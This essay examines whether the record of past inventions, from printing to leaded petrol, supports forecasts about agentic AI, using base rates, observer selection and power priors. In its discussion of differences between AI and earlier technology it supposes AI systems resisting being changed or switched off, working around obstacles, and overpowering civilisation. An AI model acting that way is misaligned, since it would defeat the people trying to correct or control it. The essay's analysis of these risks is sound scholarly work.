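# Whether the record of past technological surprises applies to agentic AI

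## The argument from past technologies

The argument from past technologies is a common reply to warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). In its everyday form, the argument is that earlier inventions caused alarm and the world coped, so it will cope with AI too. People have compared AI with the printing press, the mechanised loom, newspapers, radio, television and even coffee.

*History suggests the AI backlash will fail*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, collects many of the standard examples of technologies that spread despite objections. In the early 1470s Filippo de Strata, a Venetian monk and scribe, appealed to the Doge against the printing press. He wrote that printers were flooding the market with cheap indecent books and ruining the men who lived by writing. The Doge ignored him. In the eighteenth century the French statesman Malesherbes worried that people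 were getting their news from newspapers instead of the pulpit. In the 1930s popular articles predicted that radio would produce a generation of weak children who never went outdoors.

The article argues that opposition to AI will fail, as opposition to machinery failed. That would not make AI safe, because a technology can spread despite every objection and still do the damage that the objectors feared. The Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, lost to some 12,000 soldiers and a law that made machine-breaking a capital crime. But they had judged their own prospects correctly, since for about three decades before the 1840s, productivity and profits rose while wages and living standards did not. The world coped with the mechanised loom in the sense that later generations were much richer. The Lesotho Tribune, which makes a version of the same argument, grants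 that the critics of each invention were "always partly right, and always partly wrong". That is fair, but it doesn't help much in predicting the effects of AI unless we know which criticisms are right.

People now use this argument to answer warnings far more serious than a monk's complaint about Ovid. In November 2026, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* quoted Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, who saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or of an overthrow of the government. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expected that systems that had sped up their own development could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". The magazine called the six-month date an outlier. Most people in the small AI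 safety community expect such risks to be some years off, and many of their premises remain in dispute.

The opposite argument is just as easy to make from history. Refiners put lead in petrol, and it poisoned children for decades. Smoking was widespread long before doctors established that it causes lung cancer. Builders valued asbestos because it does not burn, and its fibres killed people decades after they had breathed them in. Few people foresaw harm on that scale, and the argument concludes that AI too will do great harm that few foresee. One reader of Transformer argued similarly in reply to the article, saying that Plato was wrong about writing but the critics of algorithmic social media were right.

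Another reader coined the name "Ad Normalis fallacy" for the reassuring version of the argument. On this view, people accept an older invention because they grew up with it, not because anyone weighed its merits. That would make it hard to sort past technologies into those that turned out fine and those that did not, because the people judging them have never lived without most of them.

### The coffee comparison

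In 2024 the essayist Scott Alexander criticized an argument from a Twitter thread that people once feared coffee and coffee turned out to be safe, so AI will be safe too. His parody used the same reasoning to conclude that, because someone once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI is also a fish.

He did try to find a better argument behind this one. The speaker may mean that most technologies do not go wrong, but people argue the same way from overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Or the speaker may mean that prophecies of doom always fail, because the world is still here. But the predictions about overpopulation and global cooling were that many people would die, not everyone, and mass death has happened often enough, in the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

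Another possibility is that the single example reminds listeners of many others, such as the panics over marijuana and violent video games, and so of how often worries come to nothing. Alexander answered that people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco, leaded petrol, OxyContin and the tensions in Europe before 1914. Anyone using "this is probably another panic" as a rule of thumb would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored warnings. He described such a count as somewhere between never done and impossible in principle, and conceded that strictly requiring one would rule out most public argument.

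The weight of an example also depends on how the speaker chose it. Suppose, with made-up figures, that either 80 per cent or 20 per cent of past alarms were false, and that the two possibilities start out equally likely. If someone draws one past alarm at random and it proves false, the probability that the 80 per cent figure is right rises from 50 to 80 per cent, because a false alarm is four times as likely under that figure. But a speaker who searches through up to fifty cases for a false alarm will almost certainly find one under either figure. Even if only 20 per cent of alarms were false, the chance that all fifty were justified is about 1 in 70,000. His example therefore barely changes the odds. Alexander made the same point without the arithmetic, and doubted that even a randomly drawn example would add much, given how much other evidence there is about what is dangerous and what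 is safe.

Alexander also noticed this kind of argument on his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns of the risks of advanced AI, has pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. Alexander had thought this a good warning against certainty that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is impossible. He later admitted that it has the same form as the coffee argument: experts were once wrong to call something impossible, so they may be wrong again. But experts have also been right to call things impossible, such as perpetual motion. The Rutherford example does refute anyone who claims to be absolutely certain, but hardly anyone claims that. Someone who doubts they will win the lottery has no reason to reconsider on hearing that somebody once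 won it.

The admission makes the criticism even-handed, because leaded petrol alone is no better evidence about AI than coffee is. Coffee is also a doubtful example of a false alarm. People once feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and, as Alexander added in a note, people who organised in them did contribute to the Glorious Revolution in England and to the French Revolution.

### From examples to rates

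A better version of either argument would start from a **base rate**, which is how often an outcome has occurred among past cases of a given kind. Suppose regulators had approved 200 medicines and later withdrawn eight of them for doing harm. The base rate of withdrawal would be 4 per cent, and the 200 medicines would be the **reference class**, the set of past cases from which the rate comes. A new painkiller would belong to that class, but also to the smaller class of painkillers, where the rate might be 1 per cent or 15. We can't settle which class to use by arithmetic, and much of the dispute about AI is over this choice.

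Taking the **outside view** means forecasting from such a record rather than from the details of the case at hand. A couple planning a new kitchen could add up the days for plumbing, tiling and wiring, or they could take the outside view and ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took. The outside view usually gives a longer estimate.

For this argument, the record has to contain **technological surprises**, which are large effects of a technology, harmful or beneficial, that its makers and assessors did not foresee. Chlorofluorocarbons are a clear example. Chemists welcomed them around 1930 as nonflammable, nontoxic refrigerants, and decades later other chemists found that they destroy the ozone layer.

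A surprise in this sense is different from a false alarm, and people who make the everyday argument confuse the two. De Strata's complaint and the radio scare are evidence about how reliable people are when they raise alarms, whereas chlorofluorocarbons were a danger that hardly anyone warned about. Even if every past alarm had been false, that would not be a reason to feel safe from dangers nobody had mentioned.

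A **historical asymmetry** is any lasting imbalance, in number or size, between the harmful and beneficial surprises in the record. The clearest candidate is that no harmful surprise has yet ended civilisation, while industrial machinery permanently raised lifespans and living standards, despite the misery of its first decades.

**Agentic AI** means AI systems that plan many-step tasks and use tools to carry them out, with little human direction between steps. The usual example is a coding agent, which receives a bug report, reads the code, tries a fix, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. Engineers build agents by connecting a language model to a "scaffold", software that gives the model its tools and manages the cycle of steps.

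Such systems can already do work that takes a person hours. According to OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the company's research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. OpenAI measured this itself.

Other measures give very different lengths, mostly because they use different tasks and success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses self-contained software tasks that a computer can mark. METR fits a curve of success against the time that human experts need, and uses it to find the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. When METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced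 panic over AI progress*, took 16 hours as the new figure and objected that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used a standard of 80 per cent success on real work inside the companies. In November he arrived at nine minutes for Google and about 16 minutes for OpenAI, the latter after his own adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Comparisons of AI with past technologies should therefore assume a system that works through long tasks unsupervised and often fails at them.

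### The argument in premises

With these terms the reassuring argument looks like this:

1. Past technological surprises were survivable, and people mostly corrected the harmful ones.
2. AI belongs with those technologies.
3. Nothing about AI changes the relevant odds.

Therefore AI's surprises will probably be survivable.

Correction here means noticing a harmful effect, tracing it to its cause, and changing or withdrawing the technology. The alarming argument has the same build:

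1. Past technologies did grave harm that few people foresaw, and correction often came late.
2. AI belongs with those technologies.
3. Nothing about AI changes the relevant odds.

Therefore AI will probably do grave harm that few people foresee.

The two conclusions are compatible, since leaded petrol did grave harm and civilisation survived it. Someone could accept both arguments and expect AI to follow the same course, with decades of damage, slow recognition of the cause and a late repair. The mirror argument therefore supports a much weaker conclusion than the warnings in Mother Jones. Cases like asbestos, however many there are, can't support a forecast that AI systems will overpower humanity, because none of those technologies did so. People who expect that outcome have to reject premise 3, that nothing about AI changes the odds, and therefore both arguments.

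The word "probably" also makes the conclusion compatible with a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that nobody survives, and few people would find that reassuring. Even someone who grants all three premises can dispute how much weight the historical asymmetry carries, and so how small a chance the record can support when the outcome in question has never happened.

Most of the other disputes are about premise 3. Critics of the comparison propose several differences between AI and earlier inventions, each of which would change the odds in a different way. Unlike asbestos, a system that pursues goals might work around an obstacle. A very general technology that spreads fast could cause harm in many places before anyone has traced the first case. AI that improves AI might leave people less time to react. A system that resists being changed or switched off would undermine correction, on which premise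 1 of the reassuring argument relies heavily.

Premise 2 is about the reference class. Those who regard AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, defend this premise. Others hold that an agent is more like an organism released into a new habitat, or an institution such as a company, than a loom, and the records of organisms and institutions look different from the record of tools. Statisticians have a stricter test, called exchangeability, for whether a past frequency carries over to a new case, and it covers premises 2 and 3 together.

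Premise 1, in both versions, is a historical claim. Testing it requires counting how many inventions did serious harm, how many alarms were false, and how often people fixed the problems in time.

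## What a count of past inventions yields

People who appeal to the record of past inventions often confuse two base rates. One is the catastrophe rate, the share of technologies that have caused human extinction or something close to it. The other is the balance between harmful and beneficial surprises. Leaded petrol worsens the balance but leaves the catastrophe rate at zero. A reassuring figure for one rate doesn't guarantee a reassuring figure for the other, because humanity could survive for centuries even if every invention did slightly more harm than good, and a single catastrophic invention could end it even if almost all other surprises were beneficial.

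### Extinctions per threatening invention

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to estimate the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at almost any mental task, would cause human extinction. He drew base rates from six reference classes, including product defects, known threats such as asteroids, and newly arrived species. He called the exercise rough and non-academic. Critics of this kind of forecasting complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other with its preferred class. Freitas-Groff replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that comparing them at least shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

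He thinks previous technologies are perhaps the class to which AGI most obviously belongs. None of them has caused human extinction, so the estimated rate is zero however many inventions are counted. That can't be a sensible estimate for the next invention, just as ten safe drives don't show that a driver will never crash.

Statisticians get round this with a prior, which is a set of probabilities that someone holds before looking at the data. Freitas-Groff used the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, known as the Jeffreys prior. It puts most of its probability near 0 and near 1, so it suits someone who thinks that threatening inventions either hardly ever or nearly always kill everyone, and has no idea which. In practice it works as though half an extinction and half a survival were already on the books. The starting estimate is half an extinction out of one invention, or 50 per cent. Each real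 invention that humanity survives adds one to the number of inventions and nothing to the number of extinctions. After n survivals the estimate is

0.5 / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2)

One survival brings it down to 25 per cent, and ten bring it down to 1 in 22, or 4.5 per cent.

To find n, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could construct a story about an extinction-like catastrophe. He then counted them in more than one way. The table gives his estimates for extinction within ten years of a threatening invention and the number of inventions each implies.

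| What he counted | n | Estimate | Rate at which a clean record has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct categories of threatening invention | 10 | 4.5% | 37% |
| Single threatening inventions | about 91 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| Past technologies that would have seemed threatening, judging by the share of emerging ones that do | about 7.5 | 5.9% | 46% |

The history behind all three rows is the same. Gunpowder, dynamite and TNT count as three survivals if listed separately, but only one if grouped as explosives. Grouping them is reasonable, because after seeing humanity survive dynamite, we learn little more from its surviving TNT. But it requires deciding how different two inventions must be to count separately, and that decision alone can change the risk estimate by a factor of eight or more. The estimate also depends on who selects the threatening inventions, since a more imaginative person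 would find more of them and so arrive at a lower risk.

The last column shows how much danger a clean record can hide. If every threatening invention had the same probability p of causing extinction, independently of the others, humanity would survive n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 0.01 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

For ten categories this is 37 per cent. If that share of categories were fatal, a civilisation would still have a 1 in 100 chance of getting through ten of them unharmed. The figure is an upper limit, not a best guess. At a rate of 6.7 per cent, the civilisation would have an even chance of getting through all ten. Freitas-Groff labels the figures in the last column as 99th percentiles, which is slightly misleading, because under his own prior the 99th percentile for ten categories is about 28 per cent.

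The estimate depends as much on the prior as on the count. Suppose someone gives the imaginary first invention the same weight but expects extinction from 1 threatening invention in 100 instead of 1 in 2. After ten survivals their estimate is 0.01/11, or about 0.09 per cent, which is a fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's. After 91 survivals it is still a fiftieth, because both people divide by n + 1. A longer record of survival lowers both estimates but does not help determine which prior is right.

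Freitas-Groff expected his extinction figures to be too high and suggested treating them as something like an upper bound. The figures start from even odds and ignore everything else people know, such as how humans have been around for hundreds of thousands of years. He gave this class far less weight overall than the class of newly arrived species.

He ran the same calculation for inventions that transformed the world, as writing and the Industrial Revolution did. This record contains positive cases, so the half that the prior adds matters less. An invention that looked potentially transformative had a 19.5 per cent chance of transforming the world within ten years, against 1.4 per cent for historic inventions in general. The estimate still varies fourteenfold depending on which inventions are counted.

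### Catastrophes per year

Lowering the threshold for what counts as a catastrophe also avoids a count of zero. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt counted events that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population in less than a decade. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. Seventeen events qualified: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. Eleven have happened since 1500, or about two a century, which gives a chance of about 2 per cent a year. Events that kill 10 per cent of humanity are about ten times rarer, at 0.2 per cent a year, or a 5 per cent chance in any 25 years.

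Steinhardt suspected that the older records are incomplete. The catastrophes he listed become more frequent in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, and so do the famines among them, even though better farming should have made famines rarer. The true rate in earlier centuries may therefore have been higher than the recorded rate.

None of the catastrophes on his list was a technological accident. He had considered adding technological disasters as a category, but their death tolls were much smaller. He concluded that new technology as such can't push the risk far above the base rate, because none of the many technologies people have introduced had caused a catastrophe by his definition. This did not reassure him about AI, which he thought shared properties, such as the ability to copy itself, with the things that had caused catastrophes.

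The zero depends partly on how people assign deaths to causes, and Steinhardt pointed out that most of these events had several. In the European colonisation of the Americas, for example, disease killed more people than war did. Ocean-going ships carried the disease across the Atlantic, but no list of catastrophes includes shipbuilding. Armies fought the world wars with machine guns, heavy artillery and aircraft, but the lists count those deaths under war. A count that attributed a share of such deaths to inventions would be above zero, but it would also have to account for the deaths they prevented. Steinhardt's broader list, which includes events that killed 0.1 per cent of humanity, has nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and only one in the second. He thought better food production and storage were a plausible reason.

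His 2 per cent is also a rate per year, so it is not comparable with Freitas-Groff's 4.5 per cent per category of invention. It measures how dangerous the world has been with whatever technologies it had at the time. To estimate the danger of one new technology from it, someone would have to say how many of the deaths that technology would cause or prevent, which is the question in dispute.

### The extinction nobody could record

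Neither count could have included a human extinction, because no one would have survived to do the counting. This is an **observer selection effect**, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Suppose that threatening inventions cause extinction either 1 time in 1,000 or 1 time in 5, and that the two rates start out equally likely. Humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving ten such inventions at the lower rate and an 11 per cent chance at the higher one. Ordinarily, a record of ten survivals would favour the lower rate by about nine to one. But anyone alive to look at the record will find that humanity survived, whichever rate is true. If that is the right way to describe the evidence, the odds stay at one to one. Freitas-Groff's estimate would likewise stay at 50 per cent however many threatening inventions humanity survived.

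The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could never have observed his own death, but his survival still needs an explanation, and he has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival is some evidence that the dangers of past inventions were small. Philosophers disagree about how far the comparison holds. The prisoner was alive before anyone fired, whereas the people now counting inventions would never have been born if an early one had killed everybody.

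Even on the stricter view, the selection effect applies only to outcomes that leave no survivors. An invention that killed a tenth of humanity would have left billions of witnesses today, or hundreds of millions a few centuries ago, and Steinhardt's count includes no such invention. If technological dangers come in all sizes, with moderate disasters more common than total ones, the absence of moderate disasters is evidence that total ones are unlikely, and the selection effect barely weakens it. But this evidence does nothing to rule out a total disaster with no smaller ones before it.

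A common reply is that the effect distorts the record of natural dangers much more than that of recent man-made ones. Freitas-Groff touches on this, remarking that selection may favour worlds with low natural risks relative to man-made ones. Our ancestors had to survive asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years before anybody could study them. Most of the technologies that could plausibly kill everyone are much younger, and nuclear weapons date only from 1945. If man-made extinction had had a 1 per cent chance in every year since then, humanity would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of surviving the next 80 years to look back on a clean record. At the same annual risk over 200,000 years, the chance of survival would be practically zero.

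So the reply is right that the recent record is less distorted, but 80 years is too short for us to learn much from survival, with or without a selection effect. Surviving that long is only about twice as likely with no risk at all as with a risk of 1 per cent a year. Someone who began by thinking these two levels of risk equally likely should still give the higher one a probability of about 30 per cent.

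### Harmful surprises against beneficial ones

This problem has little effect on the balance of surprises, since nearly all the harms and benefits left people alive to notice them. But researchers have counted only parts of that balance.

In his discussion of coffee, Scott Alexander asked for a count of false alarms compared with ignored warnings. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner (2013), comes fairly close to providing one. They wrote it for the European Environment Agency, whose first volume on early warnings had covered only dangers that people ignored. The editors of that volume had invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged. Hansen and Tickner therefore searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign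 groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms.

They accepted a case only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 passed:

- saccharin, an artificial sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that appears not to operate in humans
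- food irradiation, which US regulators were slow to allow
- swine flu, against which the US government vaccinated 40 million people in 1976 for an epidemic that never came
- Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease that did much less damage in 1971 than the US Department of Agriculture had prepared for

Two of the four false alarms were about diseases and the other two were about technologies. Twenty-eight of the other cases were real risks, including the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer. In 32 the evidence was still unsettled, and in 11 no regulator had acted. In seven the critics had looked at too narrow a range of risks, and in six the dispute was about a trade-off between risks.

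Most of the 88 alleged false alarms came from a few books and articles, several of them attacks on excessive regulation, whose writers had every reason to choose their best examples. If critics looking for needless alarms mostly found real or unsettled risks, the common claim that such alarms usually come to nothing looks doubtful, at least for chemicals, food and medicine.

But the study's rules also keep its count of false alarms low. The scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism does not count, because no government restricted the vaccine. A hazard can also remain unsettled for a very long time when the standard of proof for harmlessness is high. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If half of their 32 unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the four false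 alarms would become 20. They concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but their examples of missed dangers were case studies selected by the European Environment Agency, not the results of a search like the one they used for false alarms.

The study has a more basic limit as evidence about technologies in general, because it began with disputes about health and the environment and so leaves out every invention that nobody raised an alarm about. It also doesn't count benefits. Finding that a sweetener is harmless corrects a mistake about its dangers, but doesn't show that it was unexpectedly beneficial.

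Whether an alarm was false can also depend on whose values we judge it by. In the 2025 essay *The Doomers Were Right*, the blogger algon33 reviewed the standard examples of foolish alarm and argued that most of the warnings had come true, including those about looms and coffee houses and the old complaint that books would harm people's ability to memorise. The writer still thought the inventions worth having, but stressed that this was a modern judgement. An ancient Greek who prized the recital of epic poetry might feel that the warnings had been vindicated. The doomsayers also got a good deal wrong. For example, they predicted that coffee houses would destroy society, when they could more accurately have predicted that rebels would meet there.

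The essay contains no measurements, though some of its claims need them, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Its best examples still show why it is hard to tally harms against benefits. A weaver who lost his living in 1815 and a descendant with a wardrobe full of cheap clothes would disagree about whether to count the mechanised loom as a harm or a benefit. A harm that critics foresaw also belongs in a count of ignored warnings as much as in a count of surprises.

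The closest thing to a direct comparison of good and bad surprises comes from large projects. The economist Albert Hirschman studied eleven and concluded that ignorance often helps. In his account, planners who underestimate the difficulties start projects they would otherwise have refused, then solve the problems through ingenuity, and the net benefits are higher than expected. Hirschman called this the Hiding Hand. Bent Flyvbjerg and Cass Sunstein, in *The principle of the malevolent hiding hand*, tested the idea on a much larger sample and found that this pattern was rare. More often, the planners' optimism hid both high costs and disappointing benefits.

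That is useful evidence about surprises in projects, but projects are a special case. A surprise here is a departure from the planners' own forecast, and authorities are more likely to approve a project if its forecast is too optimistic. Bad surprises would then outnumber good ones even if planners' errors were equally common in both directions, because projects with overly pessimistic forecasts would be built less often. A new technology often has no such forecast. Many of its largest effects come from later uses that its makers never planned, and accounts of the original project would not include those effects.

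A count of projects also gives every project the same weight. If 99 railways each lose a million pounds and the hundredth opens up a region and earns a billion, the count is 99 bad surprises to one good one, although the railways together have made about £900 million.

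## When a past frequency applies to a new case

A count of past inventions, however careful, describes only those inventions. Using it as evidence about a new one is a further step, called **transfer**. Insurers take this step when they price a policy for a driver they know little about. They are usually right to, because next year's drivers are much like last year's. People disagree about how closely AI resembles past inventions.

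### Choosing the class

Any case belongs to many classes, and the problem of choosing which class's frequency to use is called the **reference class problem**. The standard advice, from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's *The Theory of Probability* (1949), is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Suppose regulators have records on 200 medicines, including 40 painkillers, three of which are injected. To judge a new injected painkiller, Reichenbach would use the record of all 40 painkillers, because three cases are too few to be reliable.

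Reichenbach's advice is harder to follow when two classes overlap. For example, regulators might have withdrawn 1 per cent of painkillers and 15 per cent of injected medicines, but have no useful figures on injected painkillers. He held that nobody can draw a conclusion without data on the overlap. AI agents present much the same problem. They are software, they may be a general-purpose technology like electricity, and some people compare them with organisms. Only AI agents belong to all these classes, and their history is too short to provide statistics on rare disasters.

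*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that every account of probability faces this problem, not only those that define probability as frequency. The only exceptions are accounts with too little content to guide anyone. For example, people who treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief can avoid choosing a class only if they allow any consistent set of beliefs. If they want beliefs to fit the evidence, they have to say which frequencies the beliefs should fit.

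Hájek's solution was to treat all probabilities as conditional. A drug has one probability of withdrawal given that it is a painkiller and another given that it is injected, but it may have no unconditional probability of withdrawal. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) builds on his argument and concludes that the real difficulty is deciding which objective facts should constrain our beliefs about a single case.

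### Would the order matter?

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti argued that for a past frequency to be a good guide, a person must already believe that the cases are **exchangeable**. Cases are exchangeable for someone if changing the order of the outcomes would not change the probability they give to the whole sequence. Suppose a drawing pin lands point-up once in three throws. Most people would think it equally likely that this happened on the first, second or third throw, so for them the throws are exchangeable.

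De Finetti proved that anyone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as though each case gave some evidence about a fixed but unknown rate. Freitas-Groff's estimate of extinction risk treats threatening inventions as such a series.

One way to test whether AI belongs in that series is to suppose that exactly one of dynamite, nuclear power and AI causes a catastrophe, without knowing which. Someone who would give each a one-in-three chance treats them as exchangeable and can give full weight to the fact that we survived the first two when judging AI, but someone who thinks AI is the most likely cause has to give that fact less weight.

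No experiment can prove that cases are exchangeable, because exchangeability is a judgement about one's own probabilities. Past inventions may not be exchangeable with one another, because weapons have become far more powerful since gunpowder and governments have learned to test medicines before anyone sells them. De Finetti also described a weaker condition, partial exchangeability, in which cases of the same type are interchangeable and the types are only related. Other painkillers are then the best evidence about a new painkiller, but antibiotics still provide some.

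### Which differences matter

AI differs from dynamite in many ways, but a difference is a **disanalogy** only if it affects the outcome in question. People need some way to tell disanalogies from differences that don't matter.

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), distinguished the similarities between two things from the causal relations within each of them. Paul Bartha's similar approach in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) holds that anyone who argues from analogy should say what produced the outcome in the known case, then check that nothing essential to it is different in the new case.

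Saccharin, for example, causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that appears not to operate in humans, which undermines the inference from rats to people. Toxicologists can ignore the fact that rats have tails, because tails play no part in the cancer.

Applying the test to inventions means asking why people survived them. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol, which had no ability to resist the ban. If humanity survived past inventions partly because it could withdraw them, then a technology that resists withdrawal differs from them in a relevant way. AI's use of silicon matters only through its consequences, such as how easily people can copy software.

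Steinhardt came close to carrying out this test in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He looked for what past drivers of catastrophe had in common, and concluded that something with a global impact must either start on a global scale, as a change in climate can, or have a means of reaching one, such as self-replication or coordination. Looms do neither, so by this reasoning their safe record is weak evidence about a technology that can copy itself. But Steinhardt also noted that most predators and new pathogens do not wipe out the species they attack, so having such a property is not enough to make something catastrophic.

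### Three chances

It is harder to explain why a catastrophe did not happen than why one did. It helps to separate three chances:

- s, the chance that a technology produces a harmful surprise
- u, the chance that people don't notice the harm in time, meaning before it is beyond repair
- c, the chance that they fail to correct it once they have noticed

Harm that nobody notices in time is already beyond repair, so the chances combine like this:

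chance of unrecovered harm = s × (u + (1 − u) × c)

With made-up values of 10 per cent for s, 20 per cent for u and 10 per cent for c, the chance of unrecovered harm is 2.8 per cent.

Each of the proposed differences between AI and earlier technologies would mainly change one or two of these chances. Goal-directedness would raise s, because a system might pursue its goal in a harmful way that nobody had thought of. Generality would also raise s, because more uses go unassessed when a technology has thousands of them. Fast diffusion and self-improvement would raise u, and self-improvement might also raise c if each new version made the last repair obsolete. Resistance to correction would raise c. AI might also lower some of these chances, for example by helping chemists recognise a new ozone-destroying gas before anyone sells it.

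In the example, doubling s raises the risk from 2.8 to 5.6 per cent, doubling u raises it to 4.6 per cent, and doubling c raises it to 3.6 per cent. If nobody could correct the technology, the risk would be 10 per cent, the same as the chance of a harmful surprise.

A record without catastrophes is evidence about the overall risk of unrecovered harm, but it doesn't separate the chance of a dangerous surprise from the chance that people fail to recover from one. Suppose the overall risk has been 0.4 per cent per invention. Perhaps 40 per cent of inventions produced a dangerous surprise, and people failed to recover from 1 in 100 of those surprises. Or perhaps only 2 per cent did, and people failed to recover from 1 in 5. If the next invention were impossible to correct, its risk would be 40 per cent in the first case but only 2 per cent in the second. Someone would have to study near misses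 and repairs case by case to tell which history is right, because both give the same overall risk of catastrophe.

### Discounting the past

People who doubt that AI is exchangeable with past inventions can still use those inventions as evidence by giving each past case a **discount weight**, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much that case counts as evidence about the new one. *Power Prior Distributions for Regression Models* (Ibrahim and Chen, 2000) calls its version of this method the power prior. The method takes the likelihood of the past data, which is how probable the data would be at each possible rate, and raises it to the power of the weight. A weight of 1 gives an ordinary Bayesian update on the past data, and a weight of 0 leaves the initial prior unchanged.

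*Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* (Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth, 2019) describes a typical use, in which doctors test a cancer drug on adults whose tumours have a particular molecular profile. Too few children have such tumours for a separate trial, so the doctors add a small group of children to the adult trial and treat the adults' results as partial evidence about how children will respond. In the example, 12 of 40 adults respond, which counts as 6 of 20 at a weight of 0.5.

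The weight given to past data can change the conclusion. Ibrahim and Chen analysed a trial of the AIDS drug AZT in 183 patients with hereditary clotting disorders, using an earlier trial with 823 patients as historical data. When the earlier trial had an average weight of 0.02, the results were compatible with AZT having no effect, but at 0.53 they indicated a benefit. Ibrahim and Chen recommended trying several weights, including low ones, rather than relying on one.

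Discounting the inventions that humanity survived is simple. At a weight of 0.5, ten survivals count as five. The table shows the estimated risk of catastrophe from the next invention after ten survivals, for two people with different priors. One uses the Jeffreys prior, as Freitas-Groff did, which starts at 50 per cent. If each survival has a weight of a, this person's estimate is 0.5 / (10a + 1). The other uses the Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior, which starts at 1 per cent and holds that view as firmly as if it came from ten earlier inventions. This person's estimate is 0.1 / (10a + 10).

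| Discount weight | Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior | Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.3% | 0.67% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.91% |
| 0 | 50% | 1% |

Both people discount the same ten survivals in the same way. When they discount the past fully, one thinks the next invention is as likely as not to cause a catastrophe, while the other still puts the risk at 1 in 100. Discounting removes the reassurance the survivals provided, but it can't raise either estimate above its starting point. So the claim that history doesn't apply to AI is not evidence that AI is dangerous.

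If a driver has made ten safe journeys but her next is in an unfamiliar car, we should rely less on her record to predict whether she will crash. If the car has faulty brakes, we should think a crash more likely than we did before we knew anything about her driving. People who warn about AI sometimes give a reason to rely less on the past record when they need a reason to think harm is more likely.

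The starting estimate matters less in medicine, because the children's own results gradually outweigh it. There are no such results for catastrophes caused by AI.

Grouping similar inventions, as Freitas-Groff did in one of his counts, has the same effect as discounting each one. If each of his roughly 91 single inventions is given a weight of 0.11, together they count as ten and give the same 4.5 per cent as his ten categories.

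### Choosing the weight

Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the best weight. Log-loss is a way of scoring forecasts that penalises confident mistakes heavily. When there is a single unknown rate, the weight that gives the lowest expected loss is

weight = 1 / (1 + 2ND)

N is the number of past cases, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities behind the past cases differ from those behind the new ones. If the probabilities are identical, D is 0 and the weight is 1. With any difference, the past record counts as at most 1/(2D) cases, however long it is.

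Suppose past inventions each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and AI has a 20 per cent chance. D is then about 0.18, and the whole history of invention should count as no more than about three cases. If AI's chance is 5 per cent, the limit is about 20 cases. These figures are rough because the formula relies on approximations that work best for larger samples. Reznik also found that giving full weight to a large but incompatible set of past data can be far worse than using none.

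The formula requires AI's rate as an input, yet that is the number everyone is trying to estimate. Reznik's results suggest that a rough guess would be good enough, since getting the weight wrong by a factor of two reduces accuracy only slightly. But estimates of AI's risk can differ by much more than that, with some people putting it at 1 per cent and others at 20.

Another way to choose the weight is to look at how much the past cases differ from one another. *The relationship between the power prior and hierarchical models* (Chen and Ibrahim, 2006) connects the discounting of old studies to models in which each study has its own rate and the rates vary around a common average. The more the rates vary, the less weight the old studies deserve. If explosives, medicines and industrial chemicals have had very different rates of serious harm, we should give them less weight in judging AI, whatever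 we think of AI itself. This method works only for harms short of extinction, because the extinction count is zero in every category and there is no variation to measure.

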